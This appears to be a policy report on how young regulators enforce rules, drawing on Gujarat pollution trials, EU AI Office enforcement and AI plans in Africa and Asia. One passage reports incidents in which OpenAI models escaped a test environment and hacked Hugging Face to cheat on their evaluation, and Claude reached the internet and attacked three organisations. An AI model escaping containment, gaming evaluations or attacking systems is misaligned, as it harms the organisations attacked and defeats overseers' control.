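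The court barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row and let the board strike off any auditor that filed false reports. These safeguards did not work, because an auditor known for leniency got more business. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and testing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently never took all the samples. The board distrusted the reports and hardly used them. An industry group sued unsuccessfully to end the audits, arguing that the board did not follow them up.

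In 2009 and 2010 the economists and the board tested a different arrangement on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half stayed under the old system. For the others, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A common pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
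- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The repeat readings also showed how inaccurate the old audits were. For particulates, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys, auditors under the old rules reported 73 per cent of plants just below the legal limit and 7 per cent above it. The engineers found 19 per cent just below and 59 per cent above. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80 per cent.

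Some firms audited plants that had hired them and, during the same period, plants that had not. They reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them, so better auditors did not cause the improvement.

Six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the comparison plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. A few extremely dirty comparison plants inflate the estimate, and capping their readings shrinks the reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300.

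The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. They probably depend on each other. An auditor who is paid more could still invent readings, and one who fears repeat readings still wants the plant to hire it again. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. A regulator that copies only the cheapest part, such as a rule on rotating auditors, should expect much less, since Gujarat's old system already had that rule.

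Research money funded the common pool that paid auditors in the experiment. A permanent scheme could instead charge each plant a fixed fee, which would keep the cost off the regulator's budget without letting the plant choose its auditor. Random assignment every year would work badly in some industries, because an auditor may need months to understand a complicated company, so Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments there. Any authority that relies on outside auditors has to decide who hires them, whether it supervises phone lenders, as Kenya's data protection office does, or developers of advanced AI.

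### Random visits and chosen ones

The same economists tested what happens if inspectors visit more often. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, summarises the experiment in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The sample was 960 plants in three districts. The comparison group of 479 received the usual inspections. Each of the other 481 was guaranteed a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. The extra inspectors were sent to plants at random, and the number of inspections more than doubled.

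*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that extra inspections raised compliance only slightly. Most of them went to ordinary plants, and random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than inspections the board chose itself. The board had been inspecting half of the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten visits a year.

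The economists then used the trial to estimate a model of the board's behaviour. In their simulations, inspections that the board assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure depends on the model, whereas they measured the weak effect of the extra visits directly in the trial.

This is evidence against giving a new regulator as little discretion as possible, at least over whom to inspect. But the board had poor information about these plants' pollution even with decades of files on them, so an authority in its second year may choose little better than at random. It could begin with complaints, as Kenya's office did with the lenders, and add some random checks to get a first unbiased estimate of how common breaches are. Discretion over inspections also carries the risk of bribery that worried Braithwaite.

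### Penalties too severe for most breaches

Inspectors who found a small breach seldom did anything that cost the plant much. The 2013 study compared the size of each breach with the board's response, over three years of inspections:

| Pollution as a multiple of the legal limit | Share of actions that were closure notices or disconnections |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | Under 10% |
| 2 to 5 | Under 40% |
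| Over 10 | Over 70% |

The other responses were letters and formal citations. In the year before the audit trial, about one in ten of the plants that filed audits had its utilities disconnected at least once. The board kept this power, its harshest, for the worst cases. Cutting off a textile factory stops its production and its workers' wages, which is hard to justify for a reading 20 per cent over the limit.

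A plant slightly above the limit therefore faced little risk of punishment even if an inspector caught it. In the expected-penalty formula, *F* was very large for such a plant, but there was almost no chance the board would impose it. This explains the results of both trials. Better audits led only the dirtiest plants to clean up, because only they faced a serious penalty once the board knew how much they polluted. Extra random visits mostly reached plants that the board would not have punished anyway.

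American research suggests that smaller penalties that regulators can use work better. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that in the year after an additional fine for water pollution, violations fell by about two thirds across the state. Other plants responded almost as strongly as the one that was fined. Non-monetary penalties had no detectable effect, and a fine reduced violations far more than an inspection did. These findings support imposing a visible sanction early, though the study was not a randomised trial and the regulators involved were well established. Inspections can also reduce pollution if plants expect consequences. Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions*, found that American plants cut air emissions by about 15 per cent after an inspection.

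### A price for every kilogram

In 2019 the Gujarat board launched a market in particulate emissions in Surat, with penalties that grew with the size of the breach. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) compared 162 plants randomly assigned to the market with 156 that stayed under the old rules. All the plants burned coal or similar fuels and had to install monitors that measured their emissions continuously.

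The board capped the total weight of particulates that plants in the market could emit in each period of four to six weeks. It gave away 80 per cent of the permits and auctioned the rest. Each permit covered one kilogram, and plants that could clean their smoke cheaply sold permits to plants that could not. After each period, plants had a week to buy any permits they still needed.

| | Old rules | Surat market |
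|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Samples on occasional visits | Continuous monitors |
| Limit | The same concentration for every plant | One permit per kilogram |
| Small breach | Usually a letter or citation | 200 rupees (under $3) per missing permit |
| Large breach | Often closure or disconnection, at the board's discretion | The same rate for more kilograms |
| Security for payment | A bank guarantee from a few plants | A deposit from every plant, usually 200,000 rupees |

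The fine was twice the maximum permit price and between 12 and 40 times what permits sold for, so buying permits was always cheaper than paying the fine. The board took the fine from the plant's deposit, which the plant then had to top up.

Two plants emitted more than their permits allowed in the first period. One was 472 kilograms over, which comes to a fine of about 94,000 rupees, and it paid. The other was 3,260 kilograms over and had never posted its deposit. The board ordered it to close. It then posted the deposit, paid 652,000 rupees (about $9,000) and reopened after two weeks. Closure was a practical threat here because posting the deposit was simple and the plant could do it in days.

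After that, plants held enough permits in 99 per cent of cases, or 97 per cent without the extra permits the board gave to plants that had been closed after the Covid-19 lockdown. Before the market, only 66 per cent of the same plants had met the old concentration limit. Greenstone and colleagues credit the early fines and a formula that left officials no choice about the amount. The two rates measure compliance with different rules, so emissions are a better test. They were 20 to 30 per cent lower in the market than in the comparison group, depending on how the researchers filled gaps in the monitors' data. Emissions were lower partly because the cap turned out stricter than the old rules, and the board tightened it further once it saw from low permit prices that cleaning up was cheap.

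The deposit was as important as the trading, because the board in Surat held the money before anyone broke a rule. The collected share of a typical fine, the *c* in the formula, was therefore close to one. Indian companies, by contrast, can leave most of a competition fine unpaid for years while they appeal. Nigeria's telecom commission also charged by the unit, but its total was too large for it to insist on, whereas Surat's rate produced sums that a factory could pay.

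The trial cannot separate the effect of the fines from that of the trading, because the comparison plants had neither. Trading cut plants' pollution control costs by an estimated 11 per cent for the same emissions. A regulator without a market could still copy the deposits and the fixed rate, but nobody has measured how much of the gain it would get.

An earlier randomised trial of the same monitors found that measurement alone had no effect on emissions, because the law allowed the board to punish a plant only on the basis of samples taken in person. Better information worked in the audit trial, where the board could act on it and did.

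By April 2025 Gujarat had moved all the original plants into the emissions market and started a second market in Ahmedabad, according to The Week's *India's first pollution market cuts emissions by 30 compliance costs by 11* (2025). Greenstone, Pande and colleagues estimate that a market covering all 906 plants in Surat that burn solid fuel would bring benefits at least 25 times its costs, mostly from fewer deaths. But Ganesan, an outside expert quoted in *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*, thinks it may be years before such trading makes an appreciable difference in India.

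### How far the results apply to young regulators

A formula that multiplies a rate by a quantity works for dust because a monitor can weigh it. The formula would also work for unregistered phone lines, missing breach reports and late filings, which can be counted. Unlawful profiling by a platform and price fixing between rivals are much harder to measure, and the formula would not fit most of the contested cases against Meta.

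The factories also could not leave, so the board had the kind of leverage that Nigeria had over MTN. The deposits depended on this leverage, since the board could close a plant that refused to post one. A foreign platform might refuse to post a deposit.

The board's age matters most when interpreting the audit trial. Plants responded to honest reports because they had seen the board cut off their neighbours' electricity. If a new regulator set up a good audit scheme before it had punished anyone, it might get accurate reports but no change in how plants behave.

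Outsiders also added to the board's capacity. Study funds paid the auditors, the inspection trial had its own resources, and the economists helped write the market's rules and sat on the committee that oversees it. Even with this help, the first permits came nine years after the market was proposed at a conference in 2010. India had no technical standards for the monitors until 2013, and private firms had to learn to install and maintain them. Before the market opened, the plants practised in two mock periods with pretend money.

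A young authority could run smaller trials. The AEA RCT Registry's *A Randomized Experiment of Offsite Compliance Monitoring Activities in Environmental Regulations* describes one planned for 2026, in which an American state regulator assigns about 126 facilities at random to a desk audit or an on-site inspection. An authority with a thousand unregistered companies could send a random half of them a reminder and the other half a notice with a deadline and a fixed penalty, then count registrations after three months. Companies that get the notice might complain of unequal treatment, so it would be safer to send it to everyone eventually and randomize only who gets it first.

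## The first bodies with powers over AI

Gujarat's pollution board had been doing inspections for decades when it tried out new rules, but the bodies that supervise AI have a few months of experience at most, and many exist only in policy documents. The European Union has gone furthest. It imposed duties on the developers of general-purpose AI models in August 2025, and a year later its AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce them. South Korea's AI law has applied since January 2026, but the government promised not to fine anyone for at least a year. Governments in Africa and South Asia have mostly published plans.

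### Europe's staged powers

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The dates have already moved once, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on some practices, such as systems that manipulate people |
| August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
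| August 2026 | The AI Office's powers over those developers; labelling rules for chatbots and AI-generated content |
| August 2027 | Duties for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need to prove compliance were late. The EU postponed those rules but kept the AI Office's powers on schedule.

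Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three escalating powers. The office can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, or if its scientific advisers warn of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself, with access that may include source code. It can then order the developer to correct a breach, reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, withdraw the model from the European market. Before an evaluation or an order, it can hold a formal dialogue with the company. If the company offers changes, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

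The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. South Africa's Information Regulator usually has to issue an order before it can fine, but the Commission does not. The 3 per cent limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, the maximum would exceed €9 billion, compared with about $40,000 in Kenya.

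Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 per cent for refusing to supply information or access, but Article 101 of the Act applies the 3 per cent ceiling to those refusals as well. A refusal is one of the easiest breaches to prove, so the AI Office could impose a very large fine without having to show that a model was dangerous.

In the year after the duties took effect and before the enforcement powers did, companies could sign a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed, but Meta did not. The Commission has promised signatories more trust and told the others to expect more requests for information. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, found the office's approach that year very cooperative. The EU therefore began with guidance and persuasion, as Ayres and Braithwaite would recommend, but companies knew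 when the enforcement powers would begin.

### Seventy-one people

The AI Office has few people for this work. According to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people just before the powers took effect. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) reports a combined 71 people in the two units that supervise compliance and model safety, fewer than the around 100 employees of Kenya's data protection office. The European Commission says the whole AI Office has more than 125 people, but many of them work on other tasks, such as promoting the use of AI.

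The Commission expects about 40 more posts in the two units during 2027. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported 38 additional people as if they were about to start work, but these are probably the same posts. If the Commission fills them all, the two units will have about 111 people. Pour Demain, a think tank that Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

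The EU AI Office has been slow to hire, for reasons familiar to other young regulators. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that at least two of the office's staff moved within a year to Britain's AI Security Institute, which began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. The British government took the opposite order to the EU, starting with technical skill rather than legal powers. Its institute tests models by agreement with the companies but cannot compel or fine them.

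The AI Office gets advice from a panel of 60 independent scientists and can appoint panel members to evaluate a model. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is the Office's lead scientific adviser. Christoph warns, however, that few independent people are qualified to assess the most advanced models.

### The first four months

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and developers of the most capable models also had to answer questions about how they manage large-scale risks. Not every developer received a request. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some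 of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). A request in August was therefore not necessarily a sign of suspicion.

By then, two incidents had given the office a more urgent subject. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in order to cheat on their evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

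The Commission first responded with a public warning on 11 September, when its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the incidents. By late November it had asked for more detail, including the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

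On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not announced an evaluation, an order or a fine against any developer.

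Four months is fast for a young authority; South Africa's Information Regulator took almost two years to issue its first enforcement notice. Critics compare the office's pace with that of the technology. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Three campaign and research groups have asked EU leaders to make the Commission follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, withdrawal. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check what companies tell it, because the strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations. Gujarat's board had the same problem when plants chose and paid their auditors.

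A fine would probably take years. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, because the Commission also enforces it. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. At that pace, a fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would come around the end of 2028, after both had replaced the models involved several times. An order or a binding commitment in 2027 would do more to prevent another escape.

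The incidents would also make a legally risky first case. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both escapes happened during tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the Commission could still treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts have doubted that the Act covers internal research. One of the two OpenAI models was the company's flagship, Sol, and the exemption would be harder to invoke if Sol was already on sale in Europe.

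India's telecom regulator also based its first major case on an uncertain point of law. It lost, but Parliament rewrote the statute within two years. The AI Office can test the limits of the Act with less work. If it asks for records of the escapes and a company refuses, arguing that the Act does not apply, a court could decide that narrow question before the Commission spends years on a full case.

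### Late national authorities

The AI Office shares enforcement of the Act with national authorities, which supervise most AI systems that companies build on someone else's model, such as a recruitment tool. Member states had to name these authorities by 2 August 2025. In June 2026 the status of these appointments was clear in only nine of the 27 countries, partly clear in twelve and unclear in six, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act. Austria, for example, had opened an advice desk but appointed no supervisor.

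The delay began to affect people in August 2026, when the labelling rules took effect. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet named its national supervisor, so Danes had no domestic route for complaints. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* warns that the Commission may take legal action against governments that miss the deadline. Postponing the high-risk rules gave governments until December 2027 to prepare for the largest part of the job, but it also reduced the pressure to hurry.

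### South Korea's year without fines

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI or with AI that makes important decisions about them, and must label realistic AI-generated images and video. Developers of models above a very high threshold of computing power must assess and reduce the risks. Large foreign companies without an office in the country must appoint a local representative.

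The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the law. It can investigate a company, order it to correct a breach, and fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The ministry said it would impose no fines for at least a year, until January 2027 at the earliest, to give companies time to adapt. It also feared that early penalties would hold back a young industry. Start-ups had complained that they were not ready and that the definitions were vague. The ministry opened a help desk for them and planned to investigate only serious cases during this period.

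The grace period makes little difference to what a large developer expects to pay. A $20,000 fine would not change the plans of a company like Google, even if the ministry caught every breach, won every appeal and collected every fine. The grace period has more effect on what the ministry learns. An authority that suspends fines can still investigate, draft orders and find out where its rules are unclear. If it suspends most investigations too, it will begin fining with little practice, as India's Competition Commission did in 2009. The ministry also promotes the AI industry, which gives it a reason to extend the grace period.

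South Korea's data protection authority has much stronger powers over the same companies. In 2022 it fined Google and Meta a total of about 100 billion won over behavioural advertising, more than three thousand times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act. In February 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek stopped new downloads of its chatbot in South Korea after the authority raised privacy concerns. It resumed them about two months later, after making changes.

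### Plans in Africa and South Asia

Most of the region's governments have started with strategies and policies, which set goals but give no one the power to punish a company.

| Country | Status | Powers over AI | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Bill, as of early 2026 | Yearly assessments, suspension of systems and fines, if the bill passes | Unknown |
| Bangladesh | Policy released in early 2026 | Impact assessments and a committee with some powers of a court, once there is a law | About a dozen officials expected at one of seven bodies |
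| Rwanda | Policy approved in April 2023 | None | Responsible AI Office not open by April 2026 |
| Ghana | Strategy launched in 2023, approved by cabinet in February 2026 | None | Responsible AI Office not created by April 2026 |
| Kenya | Strategy published in 2025; a Senate bill | None until a bill passes | No separate AI regulator |
| Pakistan | Policy approved in July 2025; a Senate bill from 2024 | None until a bill passes | No separate AI regulator |
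| India | Guidelines published in November 2025 | Those in existing laws | Existing regulators |
| South Africa | Draft policy withdrawn in April 2026 | None | None |

None of these plans came with a date on which a regulator would start to enforce rules made specifically for AI.

Nigeria was the closest to giving a regulator real powers over AI. TechTrendsKE's *Nigeria steps into AI regulation* describes a digital economy bill that would let a regulator require yearly impact assessments of high-risk systems, suspend systems that break the rules, and impose fines of up to 10 million naira (about $7,000) or 2 per cent of a company's revenue in Nigeria. The bill concentrates on areas such as finance, public administration and biometrics, where the state would have to deal with the consequences of a failure.

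The cap would be modest by Nigerian standards. A company would need $11 billion in Nigerian revenue to face a fine as large as the $220 million the competition authority imposed on Meta. Companies are likely to worry more about the power to suspend a system, which the regulator could use against a bank or lender with a Nigerian licence. TechTrendsKE expects foreign companies to comply because leaving a market of more than 220 million people is costly. Meta's threat to leave and its long delay in paying suggest that this leverage is weaker than it looks. TechTrendsKE is more sceptical about staffing, since auditors and data scientists are expensive everywhere, and expects the regulator to react to scandals while routine checks lapse.

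Bangladesh's policy is the most ambitious on paper. It includes seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems, a national language model and an oversight committee with quasi-judicial powers, according to *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (2026) by Chowdhury and Das, former Bangladeshi civil servants who now study AI. Large government databases cannot yet exchange data with each other. The planned National Data Governance Authority would probably start with a dozen officials on loan from the technology ministry, most with no background in machine learning.

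Each of the seven bodies would also need its own budget and a clearly defined area of authority. If those areas were unclear, a company could dispute which body had authority over it, as companies have disputed the authority of single regulators in India and Pakistan. Bangladesh's competition commission was slow to start, which is not an encouraging precedent.

Rwanda's government estimated that its AI policy would cost $76.5 million over five years, but by 2023 it had raised only $1.2 million, or 1.6 per cent. The whole policy would need about $15 million a year, more than twice the budget of Kenya's data protection office. The planned Responsible AI Office could open for much less, but it had not opened three years after the policy's approval. Chowdhury and Das still give Rwanda credit for concentrating on a few areas, such as health care and farming, and for investing in the basics. The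 share of Rwandans online rose from 26 to 62 per cent between 2020 and 2024.

Kenya and Pakistan have both adopted national AI plans but left penalties to separate bills. Kenya's bill would create an AI commissioner alongside the data protection commissioner. Pakistan's proposed a national AI commission that could fine offenders up to 2.5 billion rupees, almost twice what the country's Competition Commission has collected from all its cases since 2007. The AI commission would presumably face the same courts as the Competition Commission.

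India decided it did not need a new AI law for now. Its November 2025 guidelines argue that existing rules on information technology, personal data, consumer protection and crime cover most of the risks, and that a broad AI law could hold back innovation. They propose that a group of ministries and regulators coordinate policy, with advice from an expert committee and India's AI Safety Institute. The government can still add narrow rules under older laws, as it did in February 2026 when it required platforms to label AI-generated content.

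This approach spares India from founding another regulator before it is ready, but it works only as well as the bodies it relies on. The Data Protection Board, which would handle much of what AI companies do with personal data, still lacked members in November 2026.

Some governments also get help from the companies they intend to regulate. Chowdhury and Das report that a Google paper recommending cloud services guided Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy, and that Google committed $2.1 million to developing the strategy. A government with little money would find such an offer hard to refuse. But a regulator that later wanted to restrict those services would be working from a plan that Google, which sells them, helped write.

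### A new body or an existing one

South Africa has no AI policy. The government published a draft on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it on 26 April after it emerged that the draft cited academic sources that did not exist, according to *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules* (Whitehead, 2026). South Africans are debating whether the Information Regulator should supervise AI as well as data protection.

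Sizwe Snail ka Mtuze, a professor of cyber law and one of the Regulator's first members, thinks the Regulator should not be the AI regulator. Mzekandaba (2026), in *InfoReg must not be AI regulator, says ex-member*, reports his proposal for an independent AI institute that would work with the Regulator on cases involving personal data. The president would create the institute by proclamation now, with enough powers to set itself up, so that it would already exist when the policy and legislation arrived.

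The Regulator has not publicly asked for the job, but its officials describe AI as part of the work they already do. Tshepo Boikanyo, who runs its data protection division, says that the law forbids keeping personal information longer than its purpose requires, and that nobody knows what AI models do with it afterwards. A colleague, Mukelani Dimba, wants thorough audits of how developers build their systems and handle data. *InfoReg unpacks regulatory complexities posed by AI* (Mzekandaba, 2026) quotes the chairperson, Pansy Tlakula, as complaining that without a national policy "it's a free for all".

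The best argument for using an existing authority is that it can act at once. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. OpenAI restored the service about a month later with clearer privacy information and a way for users to object to training on their data. DeepSeek's withdrawal in South Korea is similar evidence. Both authorities relied on powers that courts and companies already knew. A new body first needs members, an office and a budget, and then has to survive the first challenge to its mandate. Lesotho's missing data protection commission and India's empty Board show how long that can take.

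The case for a separate institute rests mainly on workload and subject matter. South Africa's Regulator is already short of staff, and AI would add cases that need even rarer skills. Many AI risks also have little to do with personal data. Privacy lawyers have no special ability to answer the questions about security and control that arise when a model breaks into another company's computers.

A new institute would still face the staff shortage because it would recruit from the same small group of people, possibly from the Regulator itself. Snail ka Mtuze's plan would create the organisation before the law, but the Information Regulator also existed for years before it could fine anyone, and it was still not ready. The head start would help only if the institute received money to hire and real systems to test.

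EU law lets member states choose which bodies oversee AI, and their choices have differed. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) found that governments mostly relied on existing institutions rather than founding new regulators. Some gave their data protection authorities a role, while others did not. Even a rich country with an experienced data protection authority can therefore decide that another body should oversee AI.

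South Africa can divide the work without settling the whole dispute. The Regulator can investigate a lender whose scoring system misuses personal data, or a chatbot that reveals it, under its existing mandate. No South African body now tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, but a small institute could learn to do so without any power to punish, as Britain's did.

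## What the regulators' records have in common

The telecom, competition and data protection authorities have records long enough to compare, and nine of them imposed or tried to impose a large sanction. India's Data Protection Board and the other bodies that have not yet started enforcing have no results to compare.

| Regulator | Powers at the start | Age at its large sanction | Outcome in court | Share collected | Leverage over the company |
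|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, telecom | Licensing by 2001, a fixed fine per SIM card from 2011 | At least 14 years | Settled before a ruling | 32% | High: licence, masts and 60 million customers |
| India, telecom (TRAI) | Binding directions, but only advice on licences | No large fine; call-drop rule at 18 years | Lost in 1998, 2000 and 2016 | No large fine to collect | Low: the government held the licences |
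| India, competition | Advocacy from 2003, cartels from 2009 | 9 years | Set aside, imposed again, still under appeal | 9%, or 2.6% without Google | Low over cement makers, higher over Google |
| Pakistan, competition | Full set from 2007 | 2 years | Hundreds of cases stalled until 2023 | About 2% | Low |
| South Africa, data protection | Fines from 2021, normally only after an ignored order | Over 6 years | One of the two largest fines set aside, the other in dispute | 1.9% | Low over ministries |
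| Kenya, data protection | Full set, with fines capped at about $40,000 | 2 years | A compensation order set aside in 2026 | About 8% | Some over small lenders, little over large companies |
| Nigeria, competition (FCCPC) | Full set, with penalty rules from 2020 | 5 years | Upheld, except for one order | Probably nothing | Meta's users |
| Nigeria, data protection (NDPC) | Full set from 2023 | Under 2 years | Settled before a ruling | Disputed | Meta's users |
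| Nigeria, advertising (ARCON) | Fines under a 2022 Act, a power that judges later denied | Under 3 years | Voided | Nothing | Meta's users |

The shares of fines collected are only roughly comparable. India's and Pakistan's cover all the fines their competition authorities have announced, Nigeria's telecom figure covers a single fine, and Kenya's is an estimate from three fines in one month. The gap between 32 and 2 per cent probably reflects a real difference in collection, but the gap between 8 and 9 per cent does not.

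The two regulators that were oldest when they imposed their large fines collected the biggest shares of them. This is weak evidence for waiting, because those regulators also had the most leverage: MTN and Google both had huge businesses to protect. South Africa's Regulator waited more than six years and collected almost nothing from the ministries it fined.

High maximum fines did not guarantee results either. Nigeria's data protection authority can fine a large company far more than Kenya's can (up to 2 per cent of annual revenue, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026)), but it gave up its specific orders against Meta in a settlement.

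### The three views against the cases

Gradual escalation worked best for Nigeria's telecom commission, since three of the four operators complied after a deadline and small fines. The FCCPC gave Meta opportunities to answer over three years, which helped the regulator defeat Meta's complaint that it had been denied a hearing.

South Africa and India count against this view. South African law forces the Regulator to escalate in nearly every case, yet two ministries ignored its orders. India's Competition Commission spent almost six years on advice, and companies then fought its fines about as hard as Pakistani companies fought theirs. Defenders of the enforcement pyramid can reply that neither regulator could credibly threaten severe sanctions. That is fair, but it means the pyramid depends on leverage, which a regulator cannot create by acting in the right order.

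Pakistan's Competition Commission, Kenya's data protection office, the NDPC and ARCON all followed something like the advice to impose an early, visible sanction. Each announced one within its first three years, and none has shown that it collected more than about 8 per cent of the amount. Pakistan is the clearest case against the advice, because its Commission fined about twenty cement makers two years after it was set up and then spent more than a decade defending its right to exist.

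The early cases against Meta and the Pakistani cement makers did not follow the advice to start with simple cases against exposed companies. Kenya's first fine did, because Oppo had ignored an order and wanted to sell phones there. Nobody measured whether other companies behaved differently afterwards, so these cases provide little evidence on whether the approach works.

Regulators have collected fines most reliably under precise rules, which make breaches easier to prove. MTN paid a fine over SIM cards that the commission could count, and Lancet Laboratories paid one for failing to report data breaches. But a precise rule can still be unlawful, and India's Supreme Court struck down the country's call-drop rule, which was precise.

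Two cases also count against postponing broad powers until institutions mature. Google paid a penalty to India's Competition Commission over its Android terms, in a case with many contestable economic questions, and a Nigerian tribunal upheld the FCCPC's broad reading of its powers over Meta. Neither case is a complete success, because Google may get its money back and Meta has probably not paid. Institutions also did not mature just by waiting. India's Competition Commission lost its trained staff while it waited, and Lesotho never appointed a data protection commission.

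### How competition authorities mature

The table covers only nine regulators, but researchers have studied many more competition authorities. In *Lifecycles of Competition Systems* (2016), Kovacic, a former senior official at the US Federal Trade Commission, and Lopez-Galdos drew on a database of about 130 competition systems, international peer reviews, and interviews and visits in 39 jurisdictions. They concluded that it takes 20 to 25 years to tell whether a new system has taken root. Five of the nine regulators in the table are ten years old or younger, so on this view it is too early to treat even their failures as final.

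The authorities studied tended to follow one of three paths. Some rose quickly under a gifted first leader and then declined, as Venezuela's did. Others never became effective. The Dominican Republic's authority trained its staff and promoted the law, but after five years it was still waiting for the government to appoint the official who had to approve its cases. The most successful, such as Chile's and Mexico's, did not look promising at first and improved slowly. Mexico's authority took on the country's dominant phone company, Telmex, only in its second decade.

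They advise a young authority to put most of its resources into staff, procedures and knowledge, and to take on more and harder cases as its abilities grow. They use Pakistan as a warning. Its Commission won admiration for bold cases against major industries, but within a few years it was clear that it could not manage so many at once. That account rests partly on a United Nations review of Pakistan's system that Kovacic co-wrote.

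Kovacic and Lopez-Galdos still advise against waiting to enforce, because they think an authority needs some cases to train its staff, earn legitimacy and convince business managers, even if this means taking on slightly more than it can handle. Staff learn things from a first case that they cannot learn in a seminar. When Portugal's competition authority made its first surprise inspection, the company had moved across the street and the warrant gave the old address. The authority came back some days later with a new warrant and found nothing useful.

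Many countries granted every power at once because foreign advisers in the 1990s often believed that reforming governments would have only one political chance to pass a competition law, so they put everything into it. A government that plans to add fining powers later depends on a future parliament still wanting them. Bulgaria's authority had no power to fine from 1991 to 1997 and called this a serious problem, but a new law gave it the power in 1998.

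### Money, staff and judges

Bulgaria's account comes from *Lessons To Be Learnt From The Experiences Of Young Competition Agencies* (2006), by the International Competition Network (ICN), a forum of competition authorities. The ICN sent an open-ended questionnaire to about 47 authorities no more than fifteen years old, and 20 replied. Only two of the 20, South Africa's and Tunisia's, were African, and none was in South Asia.

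Nearly all the regulators complained of too little money. Competition authorities in developing countries received on average 0.06 to 0.08 per cent of their governments' non-military spending. Jamaica's authority would have needed two or three times its budget to reach that level. Armenia's government cut its authority's funding by almost half in 2002, and the authority had 66 staff when it needed 147. King'ori and Dorwart found similar shortages at Kenya's new data protection office.

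One authority in south-western Europe got a steadier income from its government, which passed on up to 7.5 per cent of the charges that seven other regulators collected from their industries. The authority's 2005 budget rose by 24 per cent to €7.8 million. Pakistani law contains a similar arrangement, but the other regulators did not pay, so the method evidently needs a finance ministry to enforce it.

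An alternative is to let an authority keep the fines it collects, and Peru's relied heavily on them. ICN warned that companies may then suspect the authority of fining them to fund itself, and none of the 20 reported particular success with the idea. In most of the cases in the table, the fines collected would not have paid many salaries.

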